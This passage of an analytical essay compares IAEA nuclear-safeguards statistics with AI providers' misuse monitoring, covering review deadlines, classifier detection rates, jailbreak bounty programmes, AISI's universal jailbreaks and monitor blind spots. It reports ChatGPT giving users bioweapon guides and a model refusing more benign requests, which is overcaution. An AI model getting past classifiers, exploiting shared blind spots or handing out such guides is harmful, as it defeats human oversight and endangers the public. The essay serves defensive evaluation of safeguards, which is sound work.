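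Work at a computer can be much quicker. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices had no more than 13 hours for even the longest tasks. A user could therefore get all the help they need from an AI system within a day, even if months of laboratory work remain. A reviewer who reads the conversation a week later may still help prevent an attack, but is too late to withhold the information.

Providers could sort flagged conversations by how close the user seems to be to being able to cause harm, much as the conversion-time table sorts material by how close it is to a weapon. Somebody asking general questions may be many months away, while somebody who describes problems with work already under way may be much closer, so reviewers should read that conversation first. A provider that instead adopted the IAEA's assumptions would suppose that every user already has a laboratory, materials and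 practical skill, and lacks only the answer. Every flag would then have a very short deadline, and reviewers would have no basis for deciding which to read first.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, reviewers examine the context of flagged activity and decide whether to dismiss it, escalate it or treat it as a violation. When the company determines that a user has committed an offence that justifies a ban, it aims to revoke access "immediately". That commitment covers only the last step, so a case could wait weeks for review without the company breaking it. In *Transparency and content moderation*, OpenAI promises to review reports from users and outsiders "as quickly as possible" but sets no deadline. The IAEA's goal of one month may be too long, but critics can judge that by comparing it with the conversion time.

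The time needed to respond depends on who has to act. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says the company may investigate a user further and, in "egregious cases", notify the police. Police can usually act against one person much faster than the Security Council can act against a government, but only if they know who and where the person is, which they may not. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* warns that terrorists who escape with nuclear material are immune to political pressure and may evade capture for a long time. An AI provider can shorten a police search by checking its customers' identities beforehand.

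### Why the average review time misleads

Suppose a provider has flagged 100 accounts, each belonging to a user who could cause serious harm 14 days after receiving an answer. These numbers, and those that follow, are invented. Team A reviews 90 accounts within one day but takes 60 days to review the other ten because they are complicated. Team B reviews every account on the tenth day.

| | Team A | Team B |
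|---|---|---|
| Average review time | 6.9 days | 10 days |
| Accounts reviewed within 14 days | 90 | 100 |
| Accounts reviewed within 7 days | 90 | 0 |

Team A has the better average, but it misses ten users who go on to cause harm. If closing the account on the day of the review is enough to stop a user, Team B stops all of them.

Now suppose that closing the account is not enough and the police need seven days to find each user, so reviews must be complete by day 7. Team A still meets the deadline in 90 cases, while Team B meets it in none. Cochran identified this problem in nuclear safeguards, where detection before the weapon is finished may still leave too little time to respond.

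A provider should therefore report the share of harmful cases it resolves before a stated deadline, set early enough to allow time for a response. The IAEA's newer targets similarly combine a probability of detection with a period of time. The total should include harmful cases that the monitor never flagged. If software flags 80% of harmful cases and reviewers resolve 90% of those in time, the provider has resolved 72% of all harmful cases in time.

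The average review time is especially misleading if the cases that take longest to review are also the most dangerous. A crude request for a weapon is easy to judge, but a long technical conversation with a capable user may need a specialist. Reviewers who want to lower their average have a reason to clear the easy cases first.

### Bans, blocks and stored records

A user who is banned after receiving an answer still has it, because closing the account does not erase what the user has saved, printed or learned. Inspectors can look for diverted plutonium, and a government can be made to surrender it, but a provider has no comparable way to take back information.

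This has apparently already happened. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons since summer 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that, according to employees, high-school biology students could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts, but by then these users already had the guides.

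A ban is still useful if the user needs more answers, because it makes every later step harder. It is least useful once the user has the last missing piece of information. At that point only action against the person can help, and the provider has to decide quickly whether to involve the police.

Blocking the answer during the conversation avoids this deadline. In Gilinsky and Sokolski's terms, a block can amount to safeguarding, while a review that finishes too late is only monitoring. But a blocking system has to decide within seconds, often without the context that makes a request look suspicious or innocent, whereas a reviewer can consider the account's whole history and ask a specialist. Providers therefore have reason to block the requests whose answers would be most dangerous, even if that means refusing some legitimate users, and to leave more ambiguous patterns to reviewers.

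They can also stop further help without waiting for a person to decide. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes such a measure for businesses that build products on its models and assign an identifier to each user. When OpenAI's system detects a violation with high confidence, it blocks that user's identifier from all future requests to GPT-5. The businesses must keep blocked users from opening new accounts. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a mistake may permanently exclude a harmless researcher. A temporary suspension until a reviewer has read the case would be just as fast and would harm innocent users less.

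Review also depends on how long the provider keeps its records. The IAEA can detect gradual diversion because its accounts cover the whole period between inventories. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user asks a series of related questions over 90 days, and software flags the account on the last day. If the provider deletes conversations after 30 days, only the last 30 days of questions remain. If review starts ten days later and deletion continues in the meantime, the reviewer sees only the last 20 days of questions. The provider would need to keep records for at least 100 days to preserve the whole series until the review.

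Longer retention reduces privacy, and nearly all the stored conversations belong to people who have done nothing wrong. A provider can limit this harm by suspending deletion only for flagged accounts. That solves the problem of the ten-day wait, but it cannot recover the first 60 days of questions, which the provider deleted before anything looked suspicious. The ordinary retention period therefore limits how slowly a pattern can develop and still be detected, however quickly the provider's reviewers work.

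## How inspectors calculate the chance of detection

Even a timely inspection can miss a diversion, because inspectors rarely measure everything and no measurement is exact. The IAEA calculates the chance of a miss differently for different materials. For countable items, such as fuel assemblies or sealed cans, the chance depends mainly on how many the inspectors check. For powders and liquids, it depends mainly on how accurately the plant can measure them.

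### Checking a sample of cans

Suppose a store contains 100 sealed cans with 2 kg of plutonium each. A state that wants one significant quantity (SQ), or 8 kg, has to empty four cans, while its records still list all 100 as full. The inspectors choose some cans at random and measure their contents. Finding one empty can is enough to detect the diversion, so they miss it only if none of the four is in their sample.

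If inspectors check 44 cans, each of the four empty cans has a 56% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all four are left out is roughly 0.56^4, or 10%, so the inspectors have about a 90% chance of detecting the diversion.

To plan an inspection, the IAEA works backwards from the chance of a miss that it is willing to accept. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives this formula:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

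N is the number of items in the store, d is the smallest number that a state would have to falsify to obtain the goal amount, and β is the accepted chance of a miss. The result, n, is the number of items to check, rounded up. For the store with 100 cans, it gives these samples:

| Detection probability | Cans to check |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6 |
| 50% | 16 |
| 90% | 44 |
| 95% | 53 |
| 99% | 69 |
| Certainty | 97 |

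In the last row, only three cans remain unchecked, so inspectors must have checked at least one of the four empty ones. Certainty of detection takes more than twice as many checks as a 90% chance, which is a practical reason for the IAEA to accept some risk of a miss.

The share of items inspectors need to check depends heavily on how much material each one contains. A statistical manual by the IAEA (1982) gives two examples with a 95% chance of detection. In the first, a plant has 360 containers with 375 grams of plutonium each. A state would have to empty 22 of them to get 8 kg, and inspectors need to check only 48, or 13%. In the second, a plant has 12,000 containers with 20 kg of low-enriched uranium each. A state would have to empty 75 of them to get 1,500 kg, and inspectors need to check only 470, or 4%. But if each of 100 containers held 8 kg of plutonium, a state would need to empty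 only one, and inspectors would have to check 90 for even a 90% chance of finding it.

Inspectors also have to check more items when the store is larger. They are looking for a fixed number of falsified items, which become a smaller proportion of the store as the total grows. If the store had 200 cans instead of 100, the inspectors would need twice as many checks. A poll estimates a proportion, so a pollster can use the same number of respondents in a large country as in a small one.

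### When the assumptions fail

The formula is a close approximation. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, by Krieger and Burr, found that it overstates the required number of samples by at most three in all cases relevant to safeguards. The other assumptions can cause larger errors.

One assumption behind the calculation is that inspectors choose items at random. An operator who knew in advance which cans they would open could leave those full and take material from the others, making the calculated probability invalid.

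The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise a falsified item when they measure it. Suppose their instrument identifies an empty can only 80% of the time. Checking 44 cans would then give an 82% chance of detection instead of 90%, and the inspectors would need 55 checks to reach 90%.

The formula also assumes that every item contains the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) examines what happens when the amounts vary and a state empties as few items as possible. If three of the 100 cans together contained enough plutonium for one SQ, 44 checks would again give only an 82% chance.

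A state might also take a little from many items instead of emptying a few. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* lists equal diversion and constant mass among the basic assumptions behind the detection probability. Taking less from each item means falsifying more items, so inspectors are more likely to select one but less likely to notice anything wrong with it. If a state took half a kilogram from each of 16 cans, 14 checks would be enough for a 90% chance of detection, provided the inspectors could recognise a can missing a quarter of its material.

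The IAEA therefore plans for three sizes of defect: gross, where all or most of an item's material is missing; partial, where some fraction is missing; and bias, where only a small fraction is missing. Inspectors check many items with a quick method and fewer with a precise one. According to the IAEA's manual, the quick method can be as simple as tipping a container to feel whether its weight is about right. The precise method may involve weighing the item and analysing a sample in a laboratory. For the 12,000 uranium containers, the manual adds 96 precise checks to the 470 quick ones, on the assumption that the quick method will miss any shortfall below 20%.

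This method still works when a diversion is split among several groups of items. The manual gives the example of a plant with seven groups and three ways of taking 1,500 kg of uranium from them. The chance of missing the loss in any one affected group is between 14% and 90%, but the chance of missing it in all of them is just under 5% in each of the three cases. This works because inspectors count finding one falsified item in any group as a detection.

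The same arithmetic would apply to several plants if the IAEA sampled each of them this thoroughly in the same period. Partitioning, in which a state takes less than an SQ from each of many plants, should therefore be less of a problem for countable items than the small size of each loss suggests. Partitioning is more serious for powders and liquids, because measurement error may hide each small loss.

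### Material unaccounted for

At a plant that processes powders or liquids, there may be nothing to count. Inspectors instead calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF), which is the recorded amount minus the measured amount:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships 790 kg, it should have 60 kg at the end. If it finds 56 kg, its MUF is 4 kg. In a store of countable items, the MUF should be zero, and any other figure points to a problem such as an accounting mistake. In a plant with powders or liquids, measurement error can even make the MUF negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium.

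Whether 4 kg is suspicious depends on the measurement error of the whole balance. The standard deviation, σ, describes the typical size of that error. If errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a plant with no diversion will have a MUF above 1.645σ only 5% of the time. An inspector who raises an alarm above that level therefore has a false-alarm probability, α, of 5%.

To detect a real loss with 90% probability, the loss has to be larger than this threshold by a further 1.282σ. For 8 kg of plutonium, this gives:

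8 kg = (1.645 + 1.282)σ, so σ = 2.7 kg

The alarm would then sound at a MUF of about 4.5 kg. With a larger measurement error, inspectors would have to accept more false alarms or a lower chance of detecting the loss.

The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists the error it expects for different types of plant, as a percentage of the material. Dividing 2.7 kg by these percentages shows roughly how much plutonium each could handle before an 8 kg loss became too small to detect with 90% probability:

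| Type of plant or store | Expected error (σ) | Largest amount of plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 550 kg |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 270 kg |
| Separate scrap storage | 4% | 68 kg |
| Separate waste storage | 25% | 11 kg |

A large reprocessing plant might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If σ is 1% of that, or 80 kg, the alarm sounds only when the MUF is above 132 kg. The chance of an alarm is about 6% if 8 kg (one SQ) is missing, compared with 5% if nothing is missing, so the test provides almost no evidence about whether one SQ is gone. For a 90% chance of an alarm, the loss would have to be about 234 kg, or 29 SQs.

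Losses are also hard to detect at smaller plants. When Thomas Cochran criticised the significant quantities, he considered a plant that handles about 800 kg a year. With an error of 1%, the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss there is 26%. The IAEA reported in 1983 that accounting could still detect the loss of one significant quantity, although sometimes with difficulty, at all but one of the safeguarded plants processing plutonium or high-enriched uranium in bulk. But these plants were small. No large plant was under safeguards yet, and most of the large plants were in countries that already had nuclear weapons.

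The expected errors in the glossary date from the 1970s, and the IAEA still compares plants with them. It also publishes international target values for individual measurements, such as one laboratory's analysis of one sample, and updates them regularly as methods improve. But to meet the 90% goal, the 8,000 kg plant would need an overall error of about 0.03%, roughly a thirtieth of the expected error.

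### Why more measurements may not help

Repeating a measurement reduces random error, because some results are too high and others too low. It does not reduce systematic error, such as when a scale always reads slightly heavy.

Suppose the large plant processes its 8,000 kg in 80 batches of 100 kg, with an error of 1 kg per batch. If the errors are random and independent, they partly cancel, and the error in the total is about 9 kg. If the errors are systematic, with every measurement wrong in the same direction, the error in the total is 80 kg. When the systematic error is so large that no number of samples can achieve the desired detection probability, the IAEA instructs planners in its manual to accept a larger chance of a miss.

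More frequent accounts make sudden losses easier to detect, because each covers less material. If the large plant drew up a balance every month with the same 1% error, σ would be about 6.7 kg, and the chance of detecting a sudden 8 kg loss would rise from 6% to 33%. But twelve tests a year also produce more false alarms. If each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a plant with no missing material has a 46% chance of at least one in a year.

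The IAEA also adds up the MUF over several periods and looks for trends. If no material is being diverted, random errors should produce apparent losses in some periods and apparent gains in others, so a steady series of losses is suspicious. A systematic error can produce the same pattern, however, so investigators have to find the cause.

All of this depends on the plant's own figures, which may be false. Inspectors can correct the plant's balance using the differences between these figures and their own measurements. This gives them their own estimate of the MUF, which they can also test.

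### What happens after an alarm

According to a footnote in the IAEA's 1983 booklet, the goal of keeping false alarms under 5% is used only to calculate sample sizes. The actual rate is "far lower", because inspectors investigate each anomaly and exclude the innocent cases before the agency reaches a conclusion.

The word "alarm" can therefore mean either a suspicious test result or an accusation against a government. If inspectors test 100 material balances at the 5% level when no material has been diverted, about five will look suspicious. These results create some work for the IAEA and some trouble for the plants, but they are not accusations.

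In the sampling plans, a single defective item counts as detection, but the IAEA's manual treats the response as a separate decision. Inspectors could check every item in the group and correct the records, though this is generally impossible. They could also give the plant a chance to improve its data before another inspection. According to the manual, they will most likely calculate how much the error affects the MUF. An incorrect label may not affect the balance, while several empty containers could mean that an SQ is missing.

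Inspectors also rely on measurement when cameras or seals show an anomaly. A seal may have broken by accident, for example. According to the IAEA's 2022 glossary, such an anomaly does not necessarily mean that anybody has removed material, and inspectors resolve it by verifying the material itself.

Following up on alarms reduces false accusations, but inspectors can also mistakenly dismiss a real diversion. Suppose, for illustration, that the first test has a 90% chance of raising an alarm when material is missing, and that the investigation has a 90% chance of confirming it. The chance that the case reaches the Board of Governors is 81%. The IAEA's detection goal of 90 to 95% covers only the first stage. The investigation also takes time, and there may be little of it if the missing material is plutonium metal.

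### Lower targets in later plans

The IAEA no longer aims for a 90% chance of detection everywhere. It can set a different probability in each country's plan, and its 2022 glossary doesn't give one figure for all countries. In the glossary's example of how to specify an inspection of fresh fuel, inspectors count the items and check them with a 50% chance of detecting gross defects.

According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the IAEA inspects less often in countries where it is confident there are no undeclared nuclear facilities, and it also lowers its detection probability goals there, so inspectors analyse fewer samples.

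In the store with 100 cans, lowering the goal from 90% to 50% would cut the number of checks from 44 to 16. Repeated inspections can make up for the lower goal if the material stays missing and the inspectors draw a fresh random sample each time. Two inspections with a 50% chance each would detect the diversion 75% of the time, and four would do so 94% of the time. But the later inspections may take place after the state has finished its weapon, so the probability of detection needs to be high within the conversion time, not just over a year.

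Baker reviewed the history of safeguards and found no case in which a state tried to divert an SQ from a facility under comprehensive IAEA safeguards, so nobody can check the targets against real diversions. A detection probability of 90% is therefore calculated from assumptions about sampling and measurement, not from the share of real diversions that inspectors caught.

### Cameras, seals and the overall probability

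The calculation also leaves out much of what the IAEA does. Most plants under safeguards have cameras or seals as well as accounts. The IAEA admitted in 1983 that it had no satisfactory way to quantify how much the cameras and seals add, and therefore "no method for calculating the overall detection probability" at a plant that combines them with accounts.

The overall chance of detection would be easy to calculate if the probability for each measure were known and independent of the others. If the accounts had a 90% chance of detecting a diversion and a camera had an 80% chance, both would miss it only 2% of the time. But it is hard to estimate how likely a camera is to record a diversion by a government that knows where the camera is, or how likely a reviewer is to recognise the diversion on film. The measures may also fail for the same reason. For example, a state that refuses to cooperate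 can make both measurement and surveillance more difficult. The IAEA also listed the type of facility, the size of the country's nuclear industry, and the agency's own staff and equipment among the factors that affect the overall probability.

The agency's statisticians knew about the problem, and the 1982 manual included the combined effectiveness of accounts, cameras and seals in its final chapter, on current developments. Forty years later, the IAEA's glossary has a chapter on containment and surveillance, the agency's term for measures such as seals and cameras. The chapter describes these measures as a complement to the accounts and gives no method for expressing their effectiveness as a probability. The agency can now set a required probability for detecting a particular kind of diversion, but this is still not an overall probability for everything it does at a plant.

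The missing figure matters most at large reprocessing plants. If the accounts have a 6% chance of detecting the loss of one SQ, almost all the assurance has to come from cameras, seals and inspectors on site. These measures may be very effective, but no calculation like the one for the cans shows this. At a store of sealed cans, by contrast, the accounts and random checks can provide most of the assurance, and the cameras add to it.

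### Counting AI chips

The sampling formula carries over most directly to AI hardware, because chips can be counted. Baker considers a hypothetical treaty under which states would declare the specialised chips used to train large AI models, and every chip would have a unique identifier. Inspectors would choose identifiers at random, ask a data centre to produce those chips, and check that they were present and that nobody had tampered with them.

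Baker estimates that inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting a serious violation. The estimate assumes that:

- a violation would require 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year;
- there are 2.5 billion suitable chips in the world, which Baker chose as a very high figure compared with production at the time;
- inspectors choose the chips independently and at random, and recognise any that violate the treaty.

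Inspectors can check a smaller sample when the violation is larger. If 100,000 of the 2.5 billion chips violate the treaty, or one in 25,000, about 58,000 checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only 10,000 do, inspectors need ten times as many checks for the same chance. Baker uses a slightly different formula from the IAEA's, adapted from Shavit's work on verifying rules for AI training, but the two give almost the same result with these numbers.

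For comparison, Baker estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year when verifying inventories and also checks 25,000 seals. The inventory figure is rough because it assumes 250 items at each of 560 facilities. If it is about right, the chip inspections would involve between a third and three and a half times as many checks as the IAEA already carries out. Even the larger number seems manageable for an international inspectorate, though checking a chip inside a working server may be harder than checking a seal.

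The number of checks depends heavily on the assumptions. With 25 million chips instead of 2.5 billion, inspectors would need only about 580 to 5,800 checks. But if 1,000 chips were enough for a serious violation, they would need almost 5.8 million checks with the original 2.5 billion chips. Google's PaLM, a language model trained on about 6,000 chips for two months, gives some support to Baker's range. The report also notes that more efficient methods may reduce the computing power needed for dangerous AI development. Inspectors would then have to lower the number of chips that the formula assumes are needed for a serious violation, and the inspection effort would rise in proportion.

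This is the same problem as the dispute over the SQ, except that the physics of plutonium does not change, even though experts disagree about how much a weapon needs. An inspectorate for AI chips might have to revise its threshold every few years, and each tenfold reduction would require ten times as many checks.

Inspectors would also need a reliable way to recognise altered chips. If they recognised only half of those they examined, they would have to examine twice as many. In Baker's account, researchers still have to develop affordable, secure ways to check hardware that also protect the owner's data.

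Random checks of declared chips cannot find chips that a state never declared. Baker would use other measures to find those, including monitoring chip factories and inspecting suspicious sites. The estimate also concerns compliance with rules on how developers train AI models, so finding every selected chip in place and intact would not show whether somebody is using a finished model to plan an attack.

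## Detection rates and false alarms in AI misuse monitoring

An AI provider does not have to sample messages to learn how people use its model, because software can screen all of them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes automated checks for dangerous biology that run on all traffic for ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks.

An inspector can miss a diversion because the sample doesn't include the empty cans, whereas a provider that screens every conversation misses a harmful one when the software classifies it as harmless, sometimes because the user has learned how to disguise it.

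IAEA inspectors get their 90% chance of detection from random selection, which a state cannot influence. But an AI provider's classifier may detect 90% of harmful requests one month and far fewer the next, if users find out what it misses. The provider can only learn the current rate by testing repeatedly.

### Detection rates in company tests

The checks on ChatGPT agent have two stages. A fast classifier first identifies messages about biology. In OpenAI's test on messages resembling real traffic, it caught 96.0% of them. A slower reasoning model then flags answers that would give dangerous help. OpenAI tested this model on difficult cases labelled by biology experts, including attacks that had got past an earlier version and requests on the border between acceptable and dangerous. The model caught 83.8% of the dangerous cases (its detection rate, or recall), and 64.7% of the cases it flagged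 were dangerous.

The 83.8% does not measure what share of real attackers the monitor would catch. OpenAI chose cases that were hard to judge, so the monitor probably does better on crude requests. But *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, warns that sophisticated users may succeed more often than the test suggests.

Results for later models also depend heavily on the test. For GPT-5.6, testers attempted six tasks related to novel biological threats, and OpenAI reported that its safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, used a different test, which mixes harmful and benign requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes its results for two models with their safeguards:

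| Model | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

Safeguards of the same generation caught 93.5% of harmful prompts in one test and 66.2% in another. Astra refused more harmful requests than its predecessor, but it also refused nearly five times as many benign ones.

OpenAI also tested its models' trained refusals without any classifiers, and the results show how much adaptation by attackers matters. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time on one set of prompts seeking severe biological help, but it refused only 10.3% of the time on another set, which attacker programs had written to defeat OpenAI's earlier models. Astra scored 99.8% on the first set and 98.2% on the second.

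Astra's second score may partly reflect that the attackers had targeted older models and had not yet adapted to this one. However, OpenAI took half of those prompts from an attacker it had left out of Astra's training, so Astra cannot simply have memorised that attacker's style.

### Attacks on Anthropic's classifiers

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give answers it should withhold. A universal jailbreak works for most of the harmful questions in a field, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than one that works once.

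*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000. Participants had to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer ten dangerous questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody obtained all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. This prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, while the model without classifiers refused 14%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

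*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents the successor system. A probe, a program that uses very little compute, monitors the model's internal activity as the model writes an answer and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a stronger classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got more than five of eight dangerous questions answered in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They compared four systems:

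| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability found in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. If the system were no better than the previous generation, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. An improvement is likely, but these counts alone do not establish it.

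An attacker who gets past a classifier may receive worse help from the model. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, its score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. They warn that attackers can probably develop methods that reduce the model's abilities less.

### Hours of expert effort

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how long an expert needs to defeat a safeguard. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

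According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the increase came from targeted investment by companies, for example in separate classifiers, and not automatically with more capable models. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* similarly quotes AISI as saying that the wide differences between systems usually depend on how much effort and money a company has put into its defences.

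AISI also found seven universal attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent over four rounds of testing before its release, and OpenAI fixed all of them. For GPT-5.5, AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for harmful cybersecurity requests. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final version worked because of a configuration problem.

The number of hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak cannot be converted into a detection probability. An attacker who has spent six hours finding one can use it for every later request until the provider notices and fixes the weakness, and six hours is very little for somebody prepared to work on a weapon for months. A low number is therefore a clear warning, but a high number shows only that one group of experts found the job hard.

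### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a provider wants to claim that its monitor detects at least 90% of harmful users. It recruits testers to behave like such users, and the monitor detects all of them. If the true detection rate were only 90%, the chance of 29 detections in a row would be 0.9^29, or 4.7%. After 29 detections in 29 independent trials, the provider can therefore claim a rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Higher claims need many more trials:

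| Claimed detection rate | Trials needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 |
| At least 95% | 59 |
| At least 99% | 299 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 |

The provider needs more trials to support the 90% claim if there are any misses, with 46 required for one miss and 61 for two.

OpenAI ran a small test of this kind for ChatGPT agent. It sent two days of its testers' traffic through its normal enforcement process. The process queued every active tester for human review, and staff banned them all. Sixteen experts took part in OpenAI's main search for biological jailbreaks. If those 16 had been the active testers, catching all of them would support a claim that the detection rate is at least 83%.

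The trials also have to be independent. Testers often try many variations of the same idea, and if a monitor detects one, it will probably detect the others. A run of 3,000 prompts based on 30 ideas may therefore provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which would support a claim of 90% but not 99.9%. For the same reason, the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final system are weaker evidence of its reliability than the same number of independent trials would be.

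Confidence intervals have a similar limit. On prompts that OpenAI classes as high-risk biology, Astra's trained refusals stopped 97.3% of the attacks written for older models, with a 95% interval from 95.6% to 98.7%. The width of this interval suggests a test of about 400 prompts. The interval accounts for chance in which prompts of this kind were sampled, but not for the possibility that somebody invents a new kind of attack.

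### Testers and real attackers

Even thousands of independent trials support a claim only about attackers who resemble the testers. No list exists of people who are planning biological attacks, so a provider cannot sample them at random, as a pollster samples registered voters, and has to rely on the testers it can recruit.

Some authorised testers have advantages that a real attacker lacks. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and access to the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off certain protections so that AISI could test others. An outsider would probably need longer to find the same weaknesses. Authorised testers also have no reason to fear the police, so they can make obvious and repeated attempts that a cautious attacker would avoid, which makes the testers easier to detect.

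Real attackers may have other advantages, such as persisting long after a tester has decided that the reward is not worth the effort. In Anthropic's bounty programme, nobody found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system without a probe to answer all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

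Participants in Anthropic's programme also had a different goal from some attackers. The programme rewarded them for universal jailbreaks, but an attacker who lacks one piece of information needs only one answer. OpenAI worries less about single answers because it expects an attacker to need repeated help at many steps. This is plausible for a novice, but a trained biologist with one remaining problem would give the monitor far fewer chances to detect misuse.

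### Repeated chances and shared blind spots

If a user does need many answers, the monitor has many chances to notice. For k independent checks, each with a probability p of detection, the overall chance is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With the 83.8% detection rate of ChatGPT agent's reasoning model, two checks would detect 97.4% of harmful users and five would detect 99.99%.

But a monitor that misses one request will probably miss similar ones. Suppose that some harmful users are completely invisible to it, because of their language, subject or method, and that checks on the others are independent. Here are three monitors that would all score 83.8% in a test with one check per user:

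| Checks per user | No invisible users | 10% invisible | 16.2% invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 97.4% | 89.6% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 90.0% | 83.8% |

A test that checks each tester once cannot distinguish these monitors. To find out which one it has, a provider needs to follow each tester over a series of requests and count how many testers the monitor never detects.

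A universal jailbreak creates this kind of blind spot because the method that hides the first request also hides later ones. OpenAI argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of steps, and that an attacker who needed a separate jailbreak for each step would have to put in far more effort.

Searching for a jailbreak is much easier to notice than using one. The testers of Anthropic's final system made about 114 attempts an hour on average, and the one successful attack took 30 hours to find. At that pace, an attacker would make about 3,400 attempts before succeeding. A monitor with only a 1% chance of flagging each attempt, independent of the others, would almost certainly flag at least one. This helps against the person who does the searching, but not against someone who receives a working method from others.

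Providers can reduce shared blind spots by combining safeguards that fail on different cases. OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. On difficult prompts from biology experts, ChatGPT agent's trained refusals failed 12.1% of the time, and its reasoning monitor missed 16.2% of dangerous cases in a separate test. If both rates held for the same prompts, about 2% of the prompts would get past both safeguards if the failures were independent, and 12.1% would if they overlapped completely.

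Cunningham and colleagues measured how closely different detectors' scores agreed on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers. The probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and it used less compute. The probe and the classifiers were trained on the same kind of data, so the benefit probably came from their use of different signals.

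### 120 users among 1.2 billion

If a provider raises an alarm when either of two safeguards is triggered, it detects more attackers but also flags more innocent people. Requiring both to be triggered lowers both numbers. For a large service, the number of innocent people flagged is the more pressing problem.

Suppose a service has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 120 are malicious, and its monitor flags 90% of the malicious users and 0.1% of the innocent ones. These numbers are invented, and the true number of malicious users is unknown. The monitor would flag 108 malicious users and 1.2 million innocent ones, so about 1 in 11,000 flagged users would be malicious.

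A second stage can help a lot. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first stage's, about 97 malicious users and 1,200 innocent ones remain flagged. About one flag in 13 is then correct, but the second stage misses 11 more malicious users.

The assumption of independent errors is again too optimistic. A virologist whose questions look dangerous to the first stage will often look dangerous to the second as well. If the second stage wrongly confirms 10% of the innocent users who reach it, instead of 0.1%, then 120,000 remain. The table also shows how many full-time reviewers the provider would need if each flagged account took 15 minutes and each reviewer worked 40 hours a week:

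| Monitor | Malicious users flagged | Innocent users flagged | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 108 | 1,200,000 | 7,500 |
| Two stages with independent errors | 97 | 1,200 | 8 |
| Two stages, 10% of innocent users confirmed | 97 | 120,000 | 750 |

The provider could hire eight specialists in biology and security without much difficulty, but hiring 750 would be hard, and hiring 7,500 is probably impossible. It could raise the threshold for a flag so that it needs fewer reviewers, but it would then detect fewer attackers. If it let flagged cases pile up instead, the reviews would come too late to be useful.

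The IAEA can plan with a false-alarm level 50 times higher, 5%, because it has few places to inspect. If it tested one material balance at each of the 560 facilities in Baker's estimate, and one facility was diverting material, it would have about 28 false alarms to investigate and a 90% chance of detecting the diversion. Its inspectors can also follow up each anomaly at the plant. A reviewer at an AI company may have little more than the conversations, which can look the same whether the user is a vaccine researcher or someone pretending to be one.

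A false-alarm rate can be a share of queries or a share of users, and Anthropic's 0.05% is a share of queries. If flags fell at random, a user who sent 30 queries a week would have a 1.5% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once that week. Among 1.2 billion such users, about 18 million would be wrongly flagged each week. In practice, flags probably cluster on people who work with sensitive subjects, so fewer people would be affected, but each of them more often.

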